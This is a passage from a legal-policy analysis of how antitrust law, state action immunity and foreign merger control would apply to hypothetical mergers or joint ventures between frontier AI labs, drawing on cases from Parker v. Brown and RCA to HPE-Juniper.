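A recent case shows what happens when the Justice Department's leaders want to end a merger challenge and its antitrust lawyers do not. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell the wireless networks that large organisations run in their buildings. Judge P. Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the history in the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). HPE was second in the US market and Juniper third, and together with the leader, Cisco, they held more than 70% of it. Juniper had grown quickly after buying Mist Systems, a start-up whose software uses AI to find network faults. HPE was worried enough to start a staff training programme called "Beat Mist". The Justice Department sued under section 7 in January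 2025.

HPE hired three advisers with connections in the new administration. One of them, Arthur Schwartz, focused on the national security agencies. In May 2025 Schwartz and HPE's chief legal officer, John Schultz, met the deputy director of the CIA and the Pentagon's head of policy, and Schwartz later spoke to the CIA's director. HPE argued that the merger would help national security by creating a stronger American supplier. Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, disagreed that creating national champions would help. HPE also offered to invest more than $70 billion in the United States over five years. Roger Alford, one of Slater's deputies, testified that she objected vehemently to including such a promise in a merger settlement.

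The Division's lawyers wanted HPE to sell the Juniper business that competed with its own. HPE refused and in June took its case to the department's leadership. Stanley Woodward, then acting associate attorney general, agreed to a settlement less than two weeks before the trial was due to start. The settlement required HPE to sell Instant On, a product line for smaller businesses that had about 0.1% of the market, and to license the code of Juniper's fault-finding software to another company. The department then fired Alford and a second deputy, William Rinner, for what it called insubordination. Alford testified that he had heard the firings were punishment for objecting to the settlement. Slater left in February 2026.

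The Tunney Act applied because the department had filed a complaint. Congress passed it in 1974, after the Nixon administration settled a case against the conglomerate ITT amid accusations that ITT had offered to help pay for the Republican convention. Under the act, the Justice Department must publish a proposed antitrust settlement, explain which alternatives it considered and allow 60 days for comments. The companies must disclose their contacts with federal officials about the settlement. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest.

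Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the proceeding, and Pitts let them collect documents and question witnesses for almost three months. A department lawyer called this a "political diversion" at the March 2026 hearing, according to a transcript from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Pitts found that both sides had broken the disclosure rules. HPE had left out Schwartz's contacts with the Justice Department and its own meetings with national security officials. The department had listed a full trial as the only alternative it considered, although it had proposed much larger asset sales. Pitts did not reject the settlement for these failings, because the states had by then uncovered the missing facts.

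On 12 August 2026 Pitts approved the settlement. The merged company would have about 27% of the market, just below the 30% in *Philadelphia National Bank*. The HHI would rise by more than 330 points to over 3,300, far above the limits in the merger guidelines. Pitts accepted that the deal might lessen competition and that blocking it would protect competition better than the settlement. But under the Tunney Act a judge can only approve or reject what the parties propose. If Pitts had rejected the settlement, the department could have lost at trial, or it could have dropped the case without the court's permission, leaving HPE with Juniper and no conditions.

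This reasoning did not rely on national security, so the case is evidence that the national security argument can persuade officials, but not that it would persuade a judge. Pitts also held that HPE's investment promises were irrelevant because they had nothing to do with the market for wireless networks. A court might likewise find a promise by merged labs to spend more on safety testing irrelevant.

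Lawyers disagree about what the case means for the Tunney Act. The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision*, by a scholar whose work Pitts cited, argues that the judge misunderstood the court's role. Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that some experts wonder whether the law still has any force. Ghosh, in *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*, takes the case as evidence that the law is still viable. The law did lead to disclosure, but only because states intervened. It did not stop the merger, and the companies were integrating their businesses during the review.

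An administration that favoured a merger of labs could avoid even the Tunney Act's disclosure requirements by never filing a complaint, because the Act applies only to settlements of cases the government has brought. It also doesn't apply to FTC settlements unless they go before a court, as Justice Department decrees do.

### State attorneys general

A state can sue under section 16 of the Clayton Act, which lets anyone threatened with loss from an antitrust violation ask a federal court for an injunction. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court held unanimously that such an injunction can order a sale of assets, whether the plaintiff is a state or a private party. American Stores, one of California's largest supermarket companies, had bought its competitor Lucky Stores. The FTC approved the deal after the company agreed to sell some shops, and California sued the next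 day. The Court rejected the companies' argument that only the federal government could have a completed merger broken up.

The Court also warned that a state or private plaintiff that waits too long may lose the right to a break-up even when the federal government could still obtain one. An attorney general who opposed Deal A would therefore want to sue before the labs closed it or soon after.

State attorneys general can sue to stop a merger that the federal government supports, but they may not win. In June 2019 a group of them sued to stop the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint, the third- and fourth-largest national mobile networks. Before the trial that December, the Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the deal on conditions, and both told the court that they supported it. In February 2020, Judge Victor Marrero found that the states had shown the merger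 to be presumptively unlawful but ruled for the companies. He concluded that Sprint was too weak to compete well on its own and that the satellite company Dish would replace it, using assets that the Justice Department had required the merging companies to sell. In 2025 Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of the spectrum it needed to run its own network.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic resembles Sprint, because both can raise money and train new models. But an administration could reuse the defence's other argument. It could require the merged lab to license its weights to a smaller company, then tell the court that this company would restore competition. The states could respond by pointing to what happened to Dish.

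States have done better in 2026. The FCC approved Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, a competing broadcaster, in March, and within weeks a federal judge in California blocked the companies from combining, according to Techdirt's *Court Blocks Republican Push To (Further) Dominate And Destroy Local Broadcast News* (2026). Thirteen states and the satellite television company DirecTV brought the antitrust case. A different court refused to suspend the FCC's approval, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says It Won't Block FCC OK Of Nexstar-Tegna Deal*, but that did not affect the antitrust case. In August the judge ruled that Nexstar's board appointments had violated the injunction, according to Bastidas's *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments* (2026).

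Nexstar wants a narrower order than a nationwide one. Its appeal came before the federal appeals court for the western states on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*), but the trial won't begin until July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*). A similar delay could ruin a merger of labs. Models become outdated within months, and two labs kept apart for more than a year might lose researchers and customers to competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the same appeals court could well hear the case.

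The threat of such a delay gives states bargaining power. In September 2026, a group of states dropped their suit against Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in return for concessions, according to Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*. States can also continue a case after the federal government settles. The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation mid-trial in March 2026, but more than 30 states continued the case, according to Arnold & Porter.

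Most states also have their own antitrust laws. California's Cartwright Act covers agreements between competitors and would apply to Deal B. The state's supreme court held in 1988 that the act did not cover mergers, so California's surest claim against Deal A would be under section 7. State law could matter most if Congress exempted the labs from federal antitrust law without also overriding the states. Colorado and Washington now require companies to send them copies of some premerger filings, as Goodwin notes. Otherwise, a state needs the companies' consent to see the filings, because federal law keeps them confidential.

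California and Delaware also have leverage over a merger involving OpenAI through charity law. Their attorneys general supervise charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, and could ask a court whether the foundation had obtained a fair price for its stake and kept to its charitable purpose.

### Customers, competitors and employees

Private plaintiffs can ask for the same injunctions as states. They can also claim damages, which the court triples. If a merged lab overcharged 20 million subscribers by $2 a month, the overcharge for one year would be $480 million and the award would be $1.44 billion, plus the plaintiffs' legal costs.

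Someone who loses money from a merger has standing to sue only if the loss comes from what makes the merger unlawful, which courts call antitrust injury. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), bowling alley owners complained that a manufacturer had bought up failing competitors and kept them open. The Supreme Court threw out their damages because they had lost profits to more competition, not less. The Court later applied the same test to requests for injunctions. Meta could not stop Deal A by arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic would build better models together. It might have standing if the merged lab planned to shut it out, for example by tying up the supply of chips.

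Customers are in a stronger position, since section 7 is meant to prevent higher prices and worse products. But only direct buyers can recover damages under federal law. A company that pays Anthropic for access to Claude could seek damages, while one that buys the same access from a cloud provider might be limited to seeking an injunction. Researchers could sue over harm to competition for their labour.

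*Steves and Sons v. JELD-WEN* shows that a single customer can successfully challenge a merger. Steves makes doors and buys the moulded panels for them. In 2012 its supplier JELD-WEN bought another panel maker, which cut the number of American suppliers from three to two. The Justice Department investigated twice and took no action. Steves sued in 2016, complaining of higher prices and lower quality, and in 2018 a jury found that the merger had violated section 7. The judge ordered JELD-WEN to sell a factory in Pennsylvania that it had acquired in the merger.

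In 2021 an appeals court upheld the sale, though it set aside the damages for profits that Steves expected to lose in the future. The court gave little weight to the department's decision not to sue, because officials can have many reasons for leaving a merger alone. JELD-WEN sold the factory in January 2025, more than twelve years after the merger. Steves was the first private plaintiff to win a contested order to break up a merger, so the case shows that customers can win one, though it does not suggest that they often will.

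A customer who wanted to stop Deal A before it closed would also need a preliminary injunction, and Section 16 requires private plaintiffs to post a bond against the losses a mistaken one would cause. Judges have discretion over the amount, but for a merger worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even a small fraction of the possible loss would be more than most customers could afford. A joint case with several states, like DirecTV's, is therefore more realistic.

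### The lawsuit over slowing AI development

Subscribers have already brought an antitrust case against four of the labs, although it does not concern a merger. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development and want to represent all US subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). They say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

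The complaint relies mostly on public statements. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They accept that each company may choose on its own to slow down, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

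To succeed, the plaintiffs must prove that the labs agreed with each other and did not merely hold similar opinions. Courts dismiss complaints that show only parallel behaviour. The Justice Department's position in other cases may help the plaintiffs. According to Arnold & Porter, the department's view is that competitors can act in concert when one invites the others to act together and they show that they accept. An essay followed by public expressions of agreement could fit that description. The labs could reply that none of them committed to a particular delay. Damages would also be hard to calculate because nobody knows which models would have appeared without the alleged agreement. Some subscribers' contracts may also require them to arbitrate instead of joining a class action.

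In the September reports the case was new, with no response from the companies and no ruling. Amodei had foreseen the problem, writing in the essay that it would help if the government mediated the labs' discussions "or at least" enabled them. Subscribers sued within six days over public statements. They would have a much simpler case against Deal A, because a merger needs a signed contract, so nobody could deny that the labs had made an agreement.

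### Foreign authorities

In 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, came close to prohibiting a merger that the US government wanted between two American companies. Boeing, the world's largest maker of passenger jets, was buying McDonnell Douglas. The FTC let the deal through on 1 July because it had concluded that McDonnell Douglas was no longer a real competitor for new airliner orders. The Commission found that Boeing already had about 64% of the world market and would gain another 6%. It also objected to contracts that made Boeing the only supplier of three large American airlines for 20 years.

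American officials warned the Commission that a prohibition would harm US defence interests, and President Clinton raised the possibility of trade retaliation. On 30 July the Commission approved the merger after Boeing promised not to enforce the exclusive contracts for ten years, to keep McDonnell Douglas's airliner business as a separate legal entity for the same period, and to license some patents from government-funded research. The Commission left the military side of the merger alone. The military and commercial sides of an AI lab merger would be harder to separate, because the same model can be used for both.

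The EU's power over foreign companies comes from their sales in Europe. Its merger rules normally apply when the companies have combined worldwide revenue above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in EU revenue. Deal A would very probably meet both conditions. The labs could not complete the merger until the Commission approved it, and a review takes 25 working days in simple cases and many months in difficult ones. If they went ahead without approval, the Commission could fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The labs could avoid the rules in future by leaving the European market, but they would lose their customers there.

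The European Commission might be more receptive to arguments about scale than American courts are. Its draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would give weight to scale, innovation and investment, as Goodwin explains. But the draft would also let it object to a merger that entrenched a dominant company or harmed competition for workers. And because the guidelines are meant to strengthen Europe's economy, a merger designed to secure American leadership would need to benefit European customers too.

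In Britain the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a merger if, for example, the company being bought has UK revenue above £100 million. Companies do not have to notify the CMA of a merger, but it can order them to keep their businesses separate while it investigates, and it can undo a completed merger. It forced Meta to sell Giphy, an American library of animated images, in 2023. It also required Getty Images and Shutterstock to sell Shutterstock's editorial business in May 2026, after the Justice Department had approved their merger without conditions.

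Deal B could avoid merger control in both the EU and the UK. The EU treats a joint venture as a merger only if it operates as an independent business in the market. A venture that trained a model solely for its parent companies would not qualify, so the Commission would have to apply the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. The labs could then argue that customers received a fair share of the benefits. British merger law would apply if one lab put an existing business into the venture, or if the deal gave one lab material influence over another's commercial policy. Material influence requires much less than control, though Vaithyanathan points out that the CMA sees no clear line between the two. If the labs only signed a contract to pool chips and researchers, the CMA would probably have to use the British law on agreements between competitors. Either authority could open a case without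 a filing from the labs, even after the joint model was on sale.

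## State action immunity and why federal encouragement is not enough

US states can make a merger immune from federal antitrust law, but the president cannot. Under the state action doctrine, federal antitrust law does not apply to restraints that a state imposes itself, or that private companies carry out under clear state policy and active state supervision. Hospitals have used the doctrine to form local monopolies. There is no equivalent immunity for companies acting at the request of federal officials.

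### Raisins, wine and the two-part test

State action immunity comes from a case about raisins. In 1940 one part of California grew almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half the world's crop. A state law let growers propose a programme to limit sales and keep prices up. Under that year's programme, growers could sell only 30% of the crop freely and had to put the rest into pools run by a committee. The price paid to growers rose from $45 a ton to $55 or more. A grower and packer named Brown, who had already contracted to sell raisins, sued to stop the programme.

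In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), Chief Justice Harlan Stone assumed that the programme would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had agreed on it among themselves. But California had adopted it and enforced it with criminal penalties. Stone found no sign that Congress had meant the Act to restrain the states, which are sovereign except where Congress validly limits their power.

He added that a state cannot give immunity just by authorising people to violate the Act, citing *Northern Securities* (1904), a merger case. The owners of two competing railroads had put them under a holding company chartered in New Jersey. The Supreme Court ordered the company broken up, even though New Jersey had allowed it to hold the shares. Similarly, Delaware's corporate law would let OpenAI and Anthropic merge, but it would not protect them from section 7.

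The U.S. Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980) turned this reasoning into a two-part test. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of allowing the restraint, and it must actively supervise that policy. California required wine producers or wholesalers to file price lists and punished wholesalers who sold for less. It charged Midcal, a wholesaler, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the listed price. California met the first requirement but failed the second because no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable, leaving what the Court called "a gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing.

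A hospital merger failed the first part in 2013. Georgia let local hospital authorities buy and lease hospitals, and the authority in Albany bought the main competitor of the city's Phoebe Putney hospital. The deal would have given the authority 86% of the hospital services sold to commercial health plans in the area, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses "State Action" Decision, Confirming Narrow Scope of Immunity* (2013). The Supreme Court held unanimously that a general power to buy hospitals is not a policy of allowing hospital monopolies. The Court had never before applied the doctrine to section 7, according to vLex's *Supreme Court Rules Phoebe Putneys Acquisition Is Not Immune*.

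The FTC (2012) had also asked whether a state policy could protect a deal that the local authority had not helped to negotiate and could not practically oversee. SCOTUSblog's *A warning about competition* notes that the Court left that question open. The FTC's victory did not undo the merger, which had closed in 2011. In 2015 the agency settled without requiring a sale, because Georgia's hospital permit system prevented one.

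The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) explains what supervision requires. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Although the board was a state agency, the Court denied it immunity because market participants controlled it and nobody supervised them.

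A supervisor must review the substance of an anticompetitive decision, have the power to veto or change it, and actually decide whether to do so. The supervisor cannot be an active participant in the market. It need not manage the companies day to day, but its review must give a "realistic assurance" that the conduct serves state policy and not just the companies' own interests.

### Ballad Health

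Tennessee and Virginia used the doctrine to allow a merger between Mountain States Health Alliance and Wellmont Health System, the two main hospital groups along their shared border. Both states had passed laws allowing such mergers if officials found that the benefits outweighed the lost competition and then supervised the merged group. Tennessee issued a certificate of public advantage, Virginia approved a parallel agreement, and the groups became Ballad Health in February 2018. FTC staff opposed the deal, but the FTC did not sue.

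Tennessee's terms limited price increases and restricted hospital closures. They also required Ballad to spend $308 million over ten years on public health, rural services and similar projects, and to prepare a plan for separating the two groups. An independent monitor checks compliance, and the state health department reviews the merger every year and can revoke the certificate.

The results have been poor on several measures. KFF Health News, a non-profit news service, reported that Ballad fell about $148 million short of its charity care obligations over four years. The median time that emergency patients spent in the emergency department before getting a hospital bed rose to nearly 11 hours, about three times as long as before the merger. Ballad blamed the pandemic and staff shortages, among other things. Tennessee continued to give Ballad top marks, using a scoring system that put little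 weight on how well the hospitals performed.

These figures show that a state can keep approving a monopoly that misses important targets. The monopoly might have missed them even without the merger, since other hospitals also had long waits after the pandemic. Revoking the certificate would mean splitting up the region's hospitals, so the threat of revocation is hard to carry out.

A state can also stop supervising. North Carolina allowed two hospitals in Asheville to combine under a similar certificate in the 1990s and ended its oversight in 2016. The hospitals stayed together, and HCA, a for-profit chain, bought them in 2019.

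### Could California shield Deal A?

California could easily meet the first part of the test by passing a law stating that OpenAI and Anthropic may merge even if the merger substantially lessens competition. A law that merely promoted the state's AI industry would not be enough under *Phoebe Putney*. The labs could lobby for the law without endangering their immunity, because the Supreme Court has refused to make an exception for officials who conspire with the companies they help.

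The certificate might also spare the labs from premerger notification. In 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana held that a hospital deal with a state certificate did not require notification.

Supervision would be much harder than for hospitals. Officials can compare the price of a hip replacement with last year's price, but a lab may replace its main model several times a year, so a customer who pays the same price may be getting a different product. A state agency would have to judge prices, usage limits and release dates, and whether the merged lab was doing the extra safety testing that had justified the merger. The agency would need technical experts, but a board controlled by people still working for the labs would itself need supervision, as North Carolina's dental board did. The Supreme Court has never decided how much supervision a merger needs, because the immunity claim in *Phoebe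 Putney* failed before the Court reached that question.

The effect on other states would not automatically defeat immunity. The Supreme Court upheld the programme in *Parker* even though between 90% and 95% of California's raisins went to other states or abroad. The Constitution's Commerce Clause is a separate limit that mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses and residents over those of other states. In 2023 the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere.

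California's raisin programme made no promises about prices in Ohio. If a California agency supervised only the prices Californians paid for AI, most of the harm from the merger would go unsupervised. If it set prices nationwide, other states and customers could argue that it was regulating commerce beyond its borders. The conditions a state would most want could also cause trouble. Tennessee could ask Ballad for local spending, but a certificate that gave Californians lower prices than other customers would invite a claim of discrimination.

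State action immunity also applies only to federal antitrust law. Texas could still sue the merged lab under its own antitrust statute, and the European Commission could still block the deal.

The White House might prefer to work with Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters. A Texas certificate would be most plausible for a merger involving SpaceXAI. For a merger of two California companies, Texas would struggle to show that it could supervise decisions made in San Francisco.

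Congress could override any such certificate by statute. The president could not do so by executive order alone, although the Justice Department could challenge a state law in court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Relying on a state AI law to protect a merger it favoured would then be awkward for the administration.

A state that owned the business itself would not have to supervise private companies. In *Midcal*, the Court noted that a state that completely controlled liquor distribution, as Virginia did, would be immune. For California, this would mean buying the labs, and Anthropic alone is worth several times the state's annual budget.

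### Encouragement from federal officials

The reason for state action immunity does not apply to the White House. In *Parker*, the Court was reluctant to assume that Congress had meant to override the states, which are separate governments with powers of their own. The president belongs to the same government as Congress and has a duty to carry out its laws. If Congress has forbidden a merger, a president's support cannot make it legal.

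Oil companies tested whether federal encouragement was enough in the 1930s. New fields in Texas were producing so much oil that small refiners were selling petrol for less than it cost to make. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let the president approve industry codes that restricted competition, and the secretary of the interior administered the oil code. In July 1934 the secretary wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, asking and authorising him to set up local committees to end price wars and stabilise prices. Justice William Douglas quotes the letter in *U. S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940).

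The large companies began buying the small refiners' surplus petrol to keep it from lowering the market price. Officials knew about the purchases. According to evidence the defendants offered, one official asked Arnott to do the same for refiners in Pennsylvania. The defendants also offered to prove that Arnott's lawyer had advised him that the secretary's letter was not quite an approval but was "for all practical purposes a complete protection".

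The Justice Department prosecuted them anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of 12 companies and five executives. Douglas wrote that even if government employees had "winked at" the purchases or tacitly approved them, the companies would have gained no immunity. Congress had made immunity available through the president's approval under the 1933 act, and the companies had not obtained that approval for their purchases. If tacit approval were enough, Douglas reasoned, officials without authority from Congress would decide national policy in its place.

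The companies continued their purchases into 1936, but Douglas held that any formal approval would have ended when the act expired in June 1935. It also made no difference that the companies shared the government's aims. Douglas noted that when Congress lifts the antitrust laws, it typically requires a designated official or agency to examine and approve the arrangement. Later examples are the voluntary agreements of the Defense Production Act and the exemptions Congress has written for some mergers.

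A letter from the president asking OpenAI and Anthropic to merge would be much like the one Arnott received. A court would judge the merger under section 7, not the per se rule against price-fixing, so the labs could still argue that the merger would do little harm to competition, but the letter would not strengthen that argument. The Justice Department sued the radio company RCA in 1930 even though the Navy had helped to create it.

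Lasting authority matters most for Deal B. If labs trained a model together under a temporary exemption, section 1 would apply to whatever they kept doing after the exemption expired.

Federal encouragement might help the labs in a criminal case. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a company accused of dumping waste in a river could defend itself by showing that federal regulations had misled it about the law. Executives who had relied on a clear official statement that their joint venture was legal could make a similar argument. That argument would not stop customers or states from seeking an injunction. The labs may also jointly ask Congress for an exemption, because antitrust law does not punish companies for petitioning the government.

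### Implied immunity

Courts sometimes infer immunity from a federal statute that does not mention antitrust, but they do so reluctantly, when the statute and the antitrust laws clearly conflict. Most of the leading cases concern the securities industry.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had cut off a securities dealer without a fair hearing. The Supreme Court allowed the dealer's antitrust claim, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no power to review how the Exchange applied its rules in individual cases. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), stockbrokers had fixed their commissions on sales below $500,000. The SEC did have power over this practice, and the Court found the brokers immune. The SEC was about to ban some fixed commissions, but it could allow them again later, and an antitrust injunction would have removed that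 option.

In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), 60 investors sued ten investment banks that sold newly issued shares, claiming that the banks had agreed to demand excessive commissions and to make customers buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court ruled for the banks, even assuming that the SEC prohibited these practices and would continue to. It reasoned that the line between legal and illegal conduct was so fine that antitrust juries might punish banks for cooperation that the SEC wanted. A merger of frontier labs would have a weak case on all four considerations the Court relied on.

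| Consideration | Share sales in *Credit Suisse* | Deal A under current law |
|---|---|---|
| Does a regulator have authority over the conduct? | Yes, the SEC | No AI regulator has authority over mergers |
| Does it use that authority? | Yes, through rules and lawsuits | There is none to use |
| Could the two sets of laws make conflicting demands? | Yes | No, the labs can obey both by staying separate |
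| Is the conduct central to the field that Congress regulated? | Yes | Congress has not regulated the structure of the AI industry |

Existing AI measures do not change these answers. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research and does not license AI companies. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, the Department of Energy works with private companies on an AI platform for science. Neither gives an official the power to decide how many labs should exist. Even an executive order that did would support implied immunity only if it carried out a statute that conflicts with antitrust law, because implied immunity reconciles one act of Congress with another.

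Export controls rest on a statute and could create a narrow conflict with antitrust law. If the Commerce Department barred labs from selling a model abroad, a customer could not use antitrust law to make them sell it. But the labs could obey that order without merging.

Even a federal regulator's formal approval may not protect a merger from antitrust law. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, the Comptroller of the Currency had approved the merger under a 1960 law that required him to consider its effect on competition. The Justice Department sued anyway. The Supreme Court held that the law did not exempt approved mergers from section 7, because Congress had not provided for an exemption and the two laws could operate together.

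A future AI regulator could change how antitrust law applies to Deal B. Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to approve joint safety tests or coordinated delays, and the agency used it. After *Credit Suisse*, a court might well dismiss an antitrust claim over the approved conduct. Congress could prevent this by stating that the antitrust laws still apply, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. If Congress wanted the regulator's approval to protect mergers too, it would be much safer to say so in the statute.

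### The government as owner, and its contractors

*Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), which FindLaw reproduces, is the ruling that would protect a federal buyer in Deal C. Flamingo, which made mail sacks, sued the Postal Service after it ended their contract, accusing it of trying to create a monopoly in mail sack production. The Supreme Court held that the Postal Service had no general immunity from lawsuits, because Congress had allowed people to sue it. But the Court also held that the Postal Service was not a "person" that the antitrust laws could bind, because it was part of the United States, which the Court had treated as outside that term since 1941.

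The same reasoning applies to what the government does after the purchase. If the Department of Energy ran the labs itself and charged high prices for its models, customers could not sue it under the Sherman Act and would have to rely on Congress to control the project.

The result could differ if Congress set up the project as a government-owned corporation. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioner* says that the Sherman Act defines "person" to include corporations that exist under federal law, and that the Clayton Act uses the same definition. In *Flamingo*, the Court said that it would have had to consider this definition if Congress had made the Postal Service a corporation. It also noted that the Postal Service did not seek profits, could not set postal rates alone and had to serve the whole country. An AI corporation that sold access to businesses at the most profitable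 price would have few of these features. FTC staff treat an agency organised as a corporation as exempt from premerger notification, so the project might avoid filing but still face a section 7 lawsuit. Making the project part of a department would remove the doubt about whether antitrust law applies to it.

Private companies that work for the project would remain subject to antitrust law, even if the government owned the models and hired the companies to run the data centres, much as it owns the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and pays a private contractor to operate it. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), an electricity company defended its refusal to carry power for competing town systems by citing restrictions in its contract with a federal agency. The Supreme Court replied that government contracting officers have no power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act.

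Contractors have some protection when they only follow government orders. In 1940 the Court held that a company building river works for the government was not liable for washing away a landowner's property, because Congress had validly authorised the work. A cloud company might use this precedent if it turned away other customers because the Department of Energy had lawfully reserved all its chips. It could not use the precedent to defend a secret agreement with another cloud company on what to charge the department. If OpenAI and Google formed a consortium to run the project, section 1 would apply to it as it would to Deal B.

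## Mergers that Washington arranged or encouraged without immunity

Federal officials have several times pushed companies to combine without any statute exempting the deal from antitrust law. In 1919 the Navy helped create the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). In the 1990s the Pentagon urged its suppliers to merge, and in 2006 it persuaded the FTC to accept a monopoly in rocket launches. The companies in all these deals depended on the antitrust agencies deciding not to sue, and RCA was sued after eleven years.

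### The Navy and RCA

At the end of the First World War, Britain dominated the world's telegraph cables, and the US Navy feared that the British company Marconi would dominate long-distance radio too. Marconi was negotiating with General Electric for exclusive use of the best transmitter then available, and had offered more than $3 million for 24 of them. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's leaders in April 1919 and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard also told Owen Young, one of the directors, in confidence that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. Most of the evidence for Wilson's involvement dates from after his death. General Electric broke off the talks with Marconi, which left it without a buyer for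 a transmitter that had cost over $1 million to develop.

The obvious solution was for General Electric to start its own radio company. Young thought the company would fail without a monopoly granted by the government, so the Navy helped draft an agreement promising that the Navy would urge Congress to grant one. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy, encouraged the plan. But the Secretary, Josephus Daniels, came back from Europe in late May and would not sign the agreement before consulting the cabinet and Congress, because it appeared to create a monopoly. He would have preferred the government to own the radio stations. General Electric went ahead without the agreement. Congress authorised a merger of rival telegraph companies in 1943, but it never passed such a law for RCA.

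Officials continued to help informally. Hooper told American Marconi, the British company's American affiliate, that foreign control had to end. Daniels promised General Electric that the Navy would keep a Californian competitor, Federal Telegraph, from building commercial transmitters until he decided about the monopoly. The British directors believed that Congress might ban foreign ownership of radio stations, and in September 1919 they sold General Electric their shares in American Marconi. The next month General Electric set up RCA, which took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff. At RCA's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at board meetings.

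RCA still could not build a complete radio system, because several companies held patents that the others needed. During the war the government had taken responsibility for any infringement, but that protection had ended. In January 1920 the Navy asked General Electric and the telephone company AT&T to end the deadlock. That July they agreed to share their patents and to divide the field, broadly into telegraph and telephone uses. Westinghouse, General Electric's main rival, joined in June 1921. General Electric would make 60% of the equipment that RCA sold, and Westinghouse 40%. Hooper had advised Young to get the government's official consent before Westinghouse joined, and Young agreed to do so but never did.

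By then the Navy had begun to regret what it had done. RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes, which were essential to radio equipment, to competing ship-radio companies or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or its maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920, and a year later told a senator that monopoly was "a very bad thing". The plan for a government charter had assumed that RCA would license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers. When Daniels declined to sign, he ended both RCA's chance of a legal monopoly and the Navy's chance to set conditions.

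The FTC began a case against RCA in 1924 and dropped it in 1928. On 13 May 1930, the Justice Department sued RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse and AT&T. Three weeks earlier, RCA had signed an agreement to take over its owners' radio factories in exchange for shares. The suit challenged that agreement and the earlier ones from 1919 to 1921. *Big Business and Radio* (Archer, 1939) gives the companies' defence that their patent agreements had ended a stalemate and so made competition possible. Young also pointed out that RCA had less than 20% of the industry's radio set sales and less than 40% of its tube sales.

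During settlement talks in 1931, the Justice Department said publicly that it had found nothing illegal in General Electric's creation of RCA. General Electric had been a supplier to radio operators, so its purchase of American Marconi changed that company's ownership without removing a competitor. The agreements with AT&T and Westinghouse, however, bound together companies that could have competed. The Navy had asked in writing for the first of those agreements, but the Justice Department still sued over it.

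The companies settled in November 1932, two days before trial, according to EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure*. The federal district court in Delaware entered the decree, *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), which gave General Electric and Westinghouse three months to dispose of about half their RCA shares and three years to dispose of the rest. Their staff had to leave RCA's board, and the companies could no longer treat the patent licences as exclusive. The companies admitted no violation, and RCA kept the factories.

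Ten years later, the Justice Department asked the court to cancel the decree because it no longer served the public interest. Maris (1942) refused in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America*. The judge held that the decree bound the government as well as the companies, which could use it to stop the government from reopening the same issues. RCA therefore got firmer protection from settling a lawsuit than from the Navy's support. That protection was limited, since a later antitrust suit ended RCA's power over licensing in 1958.

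### The defence mergers of the 1990s

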